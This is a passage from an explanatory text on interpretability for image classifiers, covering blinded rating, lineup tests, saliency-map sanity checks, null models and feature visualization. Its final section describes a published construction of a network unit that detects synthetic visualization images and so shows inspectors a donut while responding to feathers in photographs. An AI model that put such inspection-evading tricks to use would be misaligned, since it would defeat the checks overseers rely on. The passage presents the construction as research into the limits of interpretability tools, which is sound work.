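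They show how to sharpen a hypothesis about neurons that respond to one kind of feature. The claim that such neurons are the "foundation" of a network is too vague for any result to contradict. A better version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that removing the most selective ones will lower it more. It also includes a prediction for the case where the network spreads this information over many neurons. For the huskies, "the classifier is confused by backgrounds" is too vague. A sharper hypothesis is that, at equal distance, huskies with snow on most of the ground are misclassified at least twice as often as the others. If distance is the real cause, the two error rates will be about the same.

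In their 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend looking at examples. They argue that a single number hides most of what is in the data, and that in a young field nobody knows which numbers to trust. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They also describe trying a new way of breaking down a network's activity into features. The summary statistics looked promising, and they realized that these were misleading only when they later inspected the features themselves.

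Olah and Jermyn also argue that some observations need no statistics. When Robert Hooke saw cells under a microscope in the 17th century, the pattern was too detailed to be chance or a flaw in the lens, and it would have been a discovery even if he had looked at a hundred dull samples first. They call this the "signal of structure". It counts as evidence only if the structure could not have come from anywhere else. They acknowledge that some heatmaps fail this condition because they mostly repeat the structure of the photograph, and that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

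The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Leavitt and Morcos establish that an impression doesn't test a claim, and Olah and Jermyn establish that a precise measurement is of little use if nobody has checked what it measures. They differ mainly over whether a striking picture can ever be sufficient evidence on its own.

A pattern seen in a folder of misclassified images is rarely evidence about the classifier by itself. The snow in the husky photographs is real and easy to see, but it is there because of where people took the photographs, so it fails Olah and Jermyn's condition. Their objection to untested measures is also weaker here, because an error rate has a clear meaning once someone has checked the labels. Their argument is stronger at the start of a diagnosis, when the team does not yet know what to count, since a table of error rates by class and camera would not have suggested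 snow.

### Blinding the viewer

Warning people about these biases does little. BGSU describes a 1978 repetition of the Chapmans' Rorschach experiment in which giving some students instructions meant to prevent illusory correlations had no effect. A better approach is to arrange the task so that expectations influence the result less.

King and Koehler list several ways an expectation might produce an illusory link. People may consider only the links they expect, interpret unclear cases to fit their expectations, give more weight to the cases that fit, or remember those cases better. Tallying the cases on paper addresses the problems of weight and memory. To keep viewers from interpreting unclear cases to fit their expectations, the team has to hide which images the classifier got wrong.

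Suppose an engineer has looked through some of the network's mistakes and suspects that snow causes them. The first step is to write down the hypothesis, including how snow is defined, what will be compared, how many images will be checked, and what result would count against the hypothesis. Scientists call this preregistration when they file the plan publicly before collecting data. Within a team, a dated file that colleagues can see serves the same purpose.

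It is important to write down the analysis as well as the idea. Suppose the engineer could define snow in two ways, include or leave out doubtful labels, and compare all photographs or only those at equal distance. These choices give eight possible analyses, which raise the risk of a false alarm just as testing eight attributes would. The risk would be as high as 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent, if the analyses were independent, but it is somewhat lower because they overlap.

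Next, a colleague takes fresh images, shuffles the classifier's mistakes together with correctly classified photographs, and removes the labels, predictions and file names. The raters mark whether each picture shows snow. The colleague reveals which pictures the classifier got wrong only after the raters have finished, and then computes the error rates.

The raters will still make mistakes, but these no longer depend on the classifier's answer. Suppose they miss the snow in a fifth of the snowy photographs in both groups. In the first test set, where snow makes no difference, the risk ratio stays at 1.0, whereas it rose to 1.6 when the engineer overlooked snow only in the correct photographs. In the second test set, the ratio falls from 4.3 to 3.5. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller, which is safer than creating a false one.

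Blinding is not perfect, because raters may guess which huskies the classifier got wrong. In a study by Meding and colleagues, participants could tell which of two images was harder for networks about 81 percent of the time. It helps if raters do not know which attribute the team suspects, so they can mark snow, distance, fences and collars on the same form. Someone outside the project may have no theory at all. BGSU describes an experiment in which people judged which of two data sets contained a stronger link. They were right 60 percent of the time overall, and 73 percent when they had expected no link.

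At least two people should rate the same images, so that the team can report how well they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency but compares what two raters marked instead of which images two classifiers got right. Suppose one rater marks snow in 90 of 200 photographs and another in 80, and 70 of these are the same. They also agree on 100 photographs without snow, so they agree on 170 in all, or 85 percent. By chance they would agree on 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 51 percent. Then

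κ = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.69

This is fairly good agreement, but the 30 photographs on which they differ are worth discussing, still without revealing the classifier's answers. One rater may be counting snow on distant mountains, for example. The team can then make the definition more precise and have the raters mark new images.

High agreement shows that people apply a definition in the same way, not that snow causes errors or even that the two go together. In a review of handwriting research that King and Koehler cite, judges who measured objective features such as slant agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.42 when graphologists (people who claim to read personality from handwriting) said what the features meant, and 0.30 for untrained people. Despite the close agreement on measurements, most studies have found little or no link between such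 features and personality. Raters should therefore record what is in each picture and leave the link with errors to be calculated.

### Looking first and measuring afterwards

Inspection and measurement can work together, as in a study of retinal photographs. Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, although eye doctors ordinarily can't. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues looked for visible differences that might make this possible.

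Researchers trained a network to recognize sex from photographs of the retina, then studied visualizations of what it responded to and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. They tested all 14 on a separate set of photographs, and nine showed a significant difference. They tested those nine on another new set, and five showed a significant difference again. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was darker.

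If none of the 14 differences had been real, we would expect about 0.7 to pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the nine that passed are far more than expected. Looking at the visualizations was evidently a good way to find ideas but an unreliable way to tell which were right, since only five of the 14 survived both tests. Some of the nine that failed at least one test may be real differences too small to detect.

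The researchers then taught the differences to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's, and afterwards they did much better. This confirms that people can see and use the differences, but the network may ignore them. To find out whether it uses them, the researchers would have to change the vessels in a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

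### The lineup test

A team without a specific hypothesis can use a lineup test to check whether its network's mistakes have anything visible in common. The statistician Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed the test in 2009 for plots of data. It is modeled on the police lineup, in which a witness who picks the suspect out of a row of similar people provides better evidence than one who sees the suspect alone.

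For the huskies, a colleague draws 20 photographs at random from the 104 mistakes and arranges them on a page. The colleague then makes 19 more pages, each with 20 photographs drawn at random from the rest of the 2,000, and shuffles all 20 pages. A viewer who has not seen the mistakes picks the page that differs most from the others and says why. If the mistakes look no different from other husky photographs, the viewer will pick the page of mistakes with probability 1/20, or 0.05, so a correct choice is significant at the usual threshold.

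The random pages show the viewer the base rate, so no one has to count it. In the first test set, every page would contain about 12 snow photographs, so snow would not help the viewer choose. In the second, the page of mistakes would have about 12 and the others about 5 each. A viewer who picked the page with the most snow would be right about 84 percent of the time.

Several viewers give stronger evidence. If five people choose independently, and the mistakes look no different from the rest, the probability that at least k of them pick the right page is

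P = Σ C(5, i) × (1/20)^i × (19/20)^(5−i)

where the sum runs from i = k to 5 and C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. For two or more correct choices this is 0.023, and for three or more it is about 0.001.

If all the viewers see the same 20 pages, their choices are not independent. One page may stand out by luck, perhaps because it has a few unusual photographs, and all five people might pick it. If that page happens to be the one with the mistakes, the team will see five correct choices that are only as much evidence as one. In the worst case the probability is 0.05, not 0.001. Giving each viewer different photographs solves this. The engineer has just enough, since five lineups of 400 photographs use all 2,000 and need 100 of the 104 mistakes.

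The engineer has already seen the mistakes, so they cannot be one of the viewers. Viewers can practice on pages put together entirely at random to learn how often they find a convincing pattern in them. Buja and colleagues call this the "Rorschach" procedure.

The test also assumes that the random pages differ from the real one only in ways the team cares about. If a few of the "huskies" among the mistakes are mislabeled cats, viewers will easily spot that page, so the team should check the labels first. Confounders can also mislead viewers. When distance causes all the errors in the second test set, about 17 of the 20 photographs on the page of mistakes will be distant shots, compared with 6 on a random page, and viewers may pick the right page but name snow as the reason. The colleague can prevent this by putting 17 distant shots on every page. Each random page would then contain about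 12 snow photographs, like the page of mistakes, and viewers would have to guess.

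## Heatmaps that look right whatever the model learned

Blind ratings and lineups can show that errors are more common in images with snow, but not that the classifier responds to the snow. To check, an engineer might compute a heatmap for a photo of a husky that the classifier labeled "wolf". Highlighted snow would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because some popular methods produce almost the same heatmap for a network with random weights, and others highlight conspicuous objects whether or not the network learned to rely on them.

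### How heatmap methods score pixels

The simplest method uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "wolf" on image x, the heatmap value of pixel i is

E_i(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

This is the rate at which the score changes as pixel i gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes it for every pixel at once by working backward from the score through each layer to the image. For a network with two pixels and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the heatmap is the two weights.

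In a deep network, the gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes to one image. If the score has already leveled off, a very important feature can have a gradient near zero. Gradient maps also tend to look noisy, and many other methods try to fix one of these two problems.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image b, usually all black, to the photograph, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images:

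E_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU (a unit that turns negative inputs into zero) on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. Grad-CAM computes gradients only back to the last convolutional layer, so it marks coarse patches instead of fine lines.

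Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that in some networks LRP-ε, a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the pixel value. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel value. With either method, a black pixel scores zero however much it matters, and bright pixels, such as those in snow, tend to score high whatever the classifier has learned about wolves.

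### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a heatmap can help someone debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. They tested for this dependence by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the heatmaps changed.

They started with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the first. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps for the same photographs and compared them with the originals. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

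To compare two heatmaps, they ranked the pixels in each by importance and computed Spearman's rank correlation. When no two pixels tie, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and d_i is the difference between pixel i's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers computed it once with the signs of the values and once with absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. They also used structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and a measure that compares the edges in the two maps.

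The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

The results for Integrated Gradients, and for multiplying the gradient by the input, depended on the measure. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A viewer would have seen the same bird, even though the signs, which mark pixels as evidence for or against the class, no longer matched.

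For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because it has not learned what a 3 looks like. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. But Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape, with altered signs. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

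Some heatmaps look right partly because they are made by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are black and have the value zero, so the heatmap is zero there whatever the gradient is. Only the strokes can be nonzero, so even a random gradient produces a picture of the digit.

Networks can also pick out edges before any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single random filter w, three pixels wide and three high, and the output

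S(x) = Σ max(0, (w ∗ x)_ij)

where (w ∗ x)_ij is the filter's response at position (i, j). The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for those of the nine surrounding positions where the response is positive. In an evenly colored area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same value. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes and so does the value, which makes the outline visible. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

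An edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to these heatmaps without using a network. Since objects have edges, it often seems to highlight the right thing. In the husky photograph, it would trace the dog and the border of the snow, and an engineer who already suspected that the network relied on snow could easily read that as confirmation.

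### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds these tests. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network may too because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike because both correctly show a response to the digit. Most ImageNet photographs similarly show one object near the center.

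In causal terms, the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose comparing the maps across several tasks t to which an image x could belong:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [E(x; M_t) − E(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and E is the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues had used only the usual task for each image.

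Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew the right heatmap and expected a random network to produce a different one. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some pictures contained a rectangle or circle as well as a digit, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In a third, they combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all of these tasks.

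These results show that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, so its failure on standard images is not a reason to reject it for every purpose. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, and their results are of little help to an engineer examining an ordinary photograph. If a husky fills the frame and the method outlines it for any network, the outline may be correct but provides no information about the engineer's network.

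They also conclude that the randomization tests may be so easy to pass that they can't show which method is better. A method that merely turned the weights into random noise would pass perfectly. Researchers still use the tests, and sometimes read too much into the results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new type of network with built-in heatmaps, takes the low similarity after randomization to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Whether the maps help people find faults needs a separate test.

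Noisy maps tend to have low similarity whether or not the noise means anything, so comparing maps by similarity gives noisy methods an advantage. And when only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers still detect the same edges and textures, so even a faithful map might keep some of its structure. That doesn't explain the result for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer.

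### The watermark on the horses

In the best-known success of heatmaps, published in 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier that recognized horses and found that the heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark. Hinns and Martens (2025) report in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that about 20 percent of the horse images in the training set had watermarks. The watermark was more common in some classes than in others, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut.

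The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, which turned out to be informative. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that the heatmaps might have highlighted it even if it had been useless for recognizing horses. To test this, they recreated the situation with watermarks they controlled.

They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, they put a pale, translucent logo near the top of 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the logo, so it didn't help distinguish them. The third version had no logos. They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

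| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned the shortcut, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. The networks trained on balanced data did equally well on all three test sets.

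Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, a related method called Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation. They measured the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = average importance of the watermark's pixels / average importance of all pixels

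If heatmaps reveal what a network has learned, this ratio should be high for the networks with the shortcut and much lower for the others. The table shows the averages for watermarked cat pictures.

| Method | Trained on confounded data | Trained on balanced data | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
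| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

For the same pictures without the watermark, the ratio was always between 0.99 and 1.24. All five methods therefore highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for networks trained without watermarked pictures. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.79.

The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent, depending on the method, while the type of training data (confounded or balanced) explained only 2 or 3 percent. The ratio was consistently higher for the confounded networks, but the difference was far too small to recognize in a single heatmap.

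When Clark and colleagues included the networks trained without watermarks, the training data explained 8 to 31 percent of the variation. So the heatmaps did depend somewhat on training, but a viewer looking for the shortcut would have been most suspicious of the networks that could not have learned it.

### Bright pixels and reversed colors

The heatmaps may have highlighted the watermark because of its brightness or its sharp edges. To find out which, Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with reversed numbers, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures still showed the same things, and networks trained on either version classified cats and dogs about equally well.

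But the heatmaps changed a lot. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, which suggests they respond more to edges.

The reversal makes sense for methods that multiply by the pixel value, since a bright watermark now has values near zero. These methods could be defended on the grounds that a baseline of zero used to mean a black image and now means a white one, so the heatmap explains a different comparison. But someone who sees only the heatmap would not know which comparison it explains, and would draw opposite conclusions from the same picture.

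In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures, darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures, then trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. These networks relied heavily on the lightness shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the training data. Only deconvolution behaved as a useful method should. It gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

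### How far the retest reaches

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel's importance before averaging because they wanted a general measure that did not favor either class. This removed the signs, which could have helped. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the signs in Integrated Gradients maps changed with the weights, while the absolute values hardly did. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a network with the shortcut, but not in a balanced network. Signed heatmaps might therefore separate the two better, but this would need to be tested.

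The retest also left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that had most clearly passed the randomization tests. It used one type of small network, two classes and a conspicuous watermark. The researchers kept each method's default settings. Tuning them might improve the results, but the researchers argue that this usually requires knowing the right answer in advance.

A heatmap can also be faithful without revealing a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on test pictures that had them, with an AUC of 0.85 or 0.87 instead of 0.90. The unfamiliar logo evidently affected their answers, so a faithful heatmap might well highlight it. A balanced network may also need the watermark's pixels to subtract the logo from the animal behind it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It contains no information about the answer but helps remove noise from other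 inputs that do.

The experiment therefore shows that a heatmap can highlight a watermark because the network learned a shortcut, corrects for a nuisance or has met something unfamiliar, and that the heatmap doesn't distinguish between these causes. It does not prove that these heatmaps were unfaithful. The horse classifier may well have relied on its watermark, but the heatmap would probably have highlighted the watermark even if it hadn't. Likewise, an engineer who sees highlighted snow still has reason to test whether the snow is a shortcut.

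### Null models

The balanced network in the cat and dog experiment served as a null model, a system known to lack what researchers are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should compare their results against a null model whenever they explain a network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately did not correct for the number of places they tested in the salmon's brain, and a standard analysis found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions as a result.

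For a modern version, the researchers gave BERT, a language network, random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked whether its internal activity correlated with whether each review was positive. Some of the correlations were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. A simple classifier trained on the activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

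A correction for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni, would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is real and so harder to dismiss, because random layers scramble the words in a sentence without erasing all traces of them. With 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT, the researchers found that every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment well above chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Someone who had compared the trained network only with chance would have credited its training with an ability that a random network nearly matches.

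The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples in the table apply them to the huskies.

| Failure | Example with a heatmap |
|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance | The snow lights up in the five photographs the engineer happened to check, but not in most others |
| Misspecification: no explanation of the chosen kind fits well | The dog's distance causes the errors, but a heatmap can only mark places in the image |
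| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Snow and pine trees are each enough for the answer "wolf", so the evidence fits either one as the cause |
| Mismatch: the measurement is not about the claim | The heatmap measures gradient times brightness, but the engineer makes a claim about what the classifier learned |

Statistical corrections help with the first failure, and null models help mostly with the last. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because more data of the same kind will not solve it. The engineer would need a more informative test, such as changing the snow and the trees separately.

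To use null models, the researcher chooses a measure T of the effect and computes it for the real network and for B null models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose the snow gets 1.8 times the average importance in the engineer's heatmaps, and none of 20 random networks reaches that figure. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

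This test is easy to pass because a random network has learned nothing, not even to recognize fur or snow. Passing it shows that training affected the heatmaps, but not that the classifier treats snow as evidence for wolves. A better null model would lack only the shortcut. The engineer could train 20 networks on photographs in which snow is equally common for huskies and wolves. If 6 of them also reach 1.8, then p = 7/21 = 0.33, and the highlighted snow is no evidence of a shortcut.

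Training 20 networks takes time, but some null models are much quicker to make. For example, the paper suggests randomizing a single block of the network or using a partly trained version. Each null model tests a different claim, so researchers should report which one they used. These requirements do not apply to exploratory work, which aims only to find ideas worth testing.

### Comparing networks region by region

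*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that includes a comparison with a balanced network. It is designed for shortcuts that people may be unable to see, such as signs of a patient's sex in an X-ray.

OSCAR uses three networks. The test network is the one being checked. The baseline network learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute is balanced, and the attribute network learns to predict that attribute. The method computes heatmaps from all three networks for the same test images, divides each image into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across the images to produce one ranking per network.

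If the test network uses the shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's ranking by more than the baseline can explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation, which one can write as

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

where r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline networks. For example, if r_TA = 0.7, r_TB = 0.5 and r_AB = 0.4, then ρ = 0.5/0.79 = 0.63. Bright or sharp-edged regions that attract importance in all three networks should largely cancel out, which a single heatmap can't achieve.

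Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair using 10,000 photographs of faces, in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The partial correlation with the gender network was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the type of network and the choice of regions. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 for networks that detected fluid around the lungs in X-rays, with sex as the shortcut, and 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

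As the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, such as blond men, these correlations fell below zero for the hair networks and close to zero for the X-ray networks, while accuracy on the worst-served group rose. A person's gender was still easy to read from the internal activity of a ResNet-50 trained on hair color, with an AUC of 0.98 for the strongest shortcut and 0.97 for balanced data. OSCAR therefore seems to track whether a network uses an attribute, not just whether the network can recognize it.

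They also tried to repair the networks by weakening the regions associated with the shortcut and strengthening those associated with the task. For the ResNet-50 that recognized hair color, accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 21 to 75 percent. When they applied the same changes to the wrong places, accuracy on that group stayed at 21 percent on average. This result is stronger evidence than the correlations because changing the regions changed the errors. The repair did little for the two X-ray networks, raising the worst group's accuracy by about 4 points in one and lowering it by about 1 point in the other.

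OSCAR needs a recorded attribute and aligned images, in which a given region always shows the same part of a face or chest. Photographs of huskies are not aligned this way. OSCAR computes its p-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, and they are probably too small because neighboring regions tend to have similar importance and so are not independent. If the underlying heatmaps are poor, the rankings will also be poor.

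### Adding up heatmaps by object

For objects that appear in different places, Hinns and Martens developed Segment Attribution Tables. A second model divides each picture into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The method averages the heatmap over each part:

ā = |(1/Z) Σ E_i|

The method sums over the Z pixels in each part, ranks the parts within each picture, and averages the results over many pictures. A watermark that moves from corner to corner would still occupy one row of the table. The method takes the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative values within a part can cancel out. Clark and colleagues prevented this by taking the absolute value at each pixel.

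Hinns and Martens tested the tables on horses and zebras from ImageNet. They trained several networks, each with watermarks in the corners of a different share of the zebra training images. They then used a version of LRP to compute heatmaps for test images that all had watermarks. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15 percent of the zebra training images had it. Accuracy was still little affected at that share. Even at 25 percent, adding watermarks to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, though the change reached 50 points at the highest shares. At those shares, the networks classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

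The watermark's importance thus grew with the strength of the shortcut, whereas Clark and colleagues found the highest importance in networks trained on images without watermarks. The studies treated signs differently, which may explain part of this contrast, but they also used different images, networks and versions of LRP. Hinns and Martens did not train a network on data where watermarks were equally common on horses and zebras, so their test can't show whether the tables would wrongly flag a watermark that doesn't help distinguish the two animals.

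In another test, they compared two networks that recognized actions such as climbing and fishing. One had learned from pictures in which each action almost always took place in the same surroundings, and the other from more varied pictures. The person had more importance in the second network's tables for all three actions they examined, and rocks and water generally had less. Comparing two networks this way is more informative than reading one table alone, because bright or sharp-edged objects have the same advantage in both.

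The tables also depend on the detection model that finds the parts. In one version, a part that this model misses in a picture ranks last for that picture, so parts that are easy to detect rise in the table even if the classifier gives them no extra weight. In the zebra test, the researchers gave the detection model a list of 12 parts to look for, in which they had replaced "neck" with "watermark". An engineer who hadn't thought of watermarks would have received a table without a watermark row.

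## Reading a neuron from the images that excite it

A heatmap can show where in a photograph a network responded, but not which feature it responded to. If the heatmap highlights the snow around a husky, the network may be responding to snow, to whiteness or to a soft texture. To find out which, an engineer might look for a neuron that responds strongly to the misclassified huskies and examine the other images that excite it. If they all show snow, the engineer will probably call it a "snow" neuron and conclude that snow causes the errors.

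### From top images to a label

To label a neuron, researchers look for something its top-activating images have in common. In many networks, the unit they study is a channel, which applies one filter at every position in the image. They therefore average the channel's responses over all positions before ranking the images.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer does this with 50,000 photographs, and all of a neuron's top 100 images show dogs. The label "dog" could still mislead, because the neuron also responds, less strongly, to another 900 images, and only 200 of those show dogs. Dogs therefore appear in 300 of the 1,000 images that activate it, or 30 percent. The dataset contains 5,000 photographs of dogs, so the neuron responds to only 6 percent of them.

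The neuron might really be detecting tight curls. It would then respond most strongly to poodles, more weakly to sheep, wigs and shaggy rugs, and not at all to the 4,700 dogs with straight coats. The label "dog" has some basis, since dogs appear in 30 percent of the photographs that activate the neuron but only 10 percent of all the photographs. But it poorly predicts how the neuron will respond to a new picture, and someone who looked only at the top 100 images couldn't tell.

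### Images made to excite a neuron

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images can separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely tends to appear alongside it. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, but an algorithm that changes pixels to increase the response of a neuron that detects eyes can produce an image of the eyes alone.

Simply maximizing the response tends to fill the image with fine, noisy patterns, so researchers add regularizers, which are terms or steps that push the image towards a more natural appearance. One can write the usual objective as

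maximize E[f(t(x))] − λR(x)

where f is the neuron's response to image x, and t is a small random shift, rotation or change of size. E is the average over these changes, so the image has to excite the neuron even after someone nudges it. R is a penalty, such as the total difference in brightness between neighboring pixels, and λ sets its strength.

For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 optimization steps. Each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The algorithm also adjusted colors and spatial frequencies instead of raw pixels, which made noisy patterns slower to form.

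A stronger regularizer is a learned prior, a second model trained on photographs that restricts the search to realistic images. It gives the most lifelike results, but makes it unclear which parts of the picture came from the network and which from the prior. Weaker regularizers also have drawbacks. For example, a penalty on fine detail suppresses real edges along with noise.

A single optimized image can mislead in the same way as the top photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The researchers then generated several images at once, optimizing them to differ from each other as well as to excite the neuron. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited it broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar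 texture and color. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single label fits it.

### Tuning until the picture makes sense

An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that this research tunes the pictures twice. The algorithm adjusts the pixels to excite the neuron, and the researchers adjust the algorithm until people can make sense of the pictures. For example, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new regularizers because earlier methods had produced less recognizable images. The essay compares adjusting the algorithm in this way to trying one statistical analysis after another until a result is significant. If researchers keep only the methods that give intelligible pictures, those pictures are poor evidence that neurons detect intelligible things.

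The regularizers may also remove patterns that the neuron responds to. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can classify photographs using patterns too faint for people to see. Some of the "noise" that researchers suppress might be such patterns, and the essay notes that nobody has ruled this out.

The objection has limits. Settings that are the same for every neuron can't explain why one picture shows fur and another shows wheels, though they could explain why both show something recognizable. The essay accepts feature visualization as exploratory work, and suggests that the pictures show the most intelligible part of what a neuron does. An engineer using the pictures as evidence should at least fix the settings before looking at the neuron, and try the same settings on a random network as a null model.

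### Networks with misleading visualizations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how they treat photographs. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then trained a small detector E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualization. One can write the response of the new, deceptive unit as

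A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to photographs of feathers, but anyone who visualizes it gets a donut.

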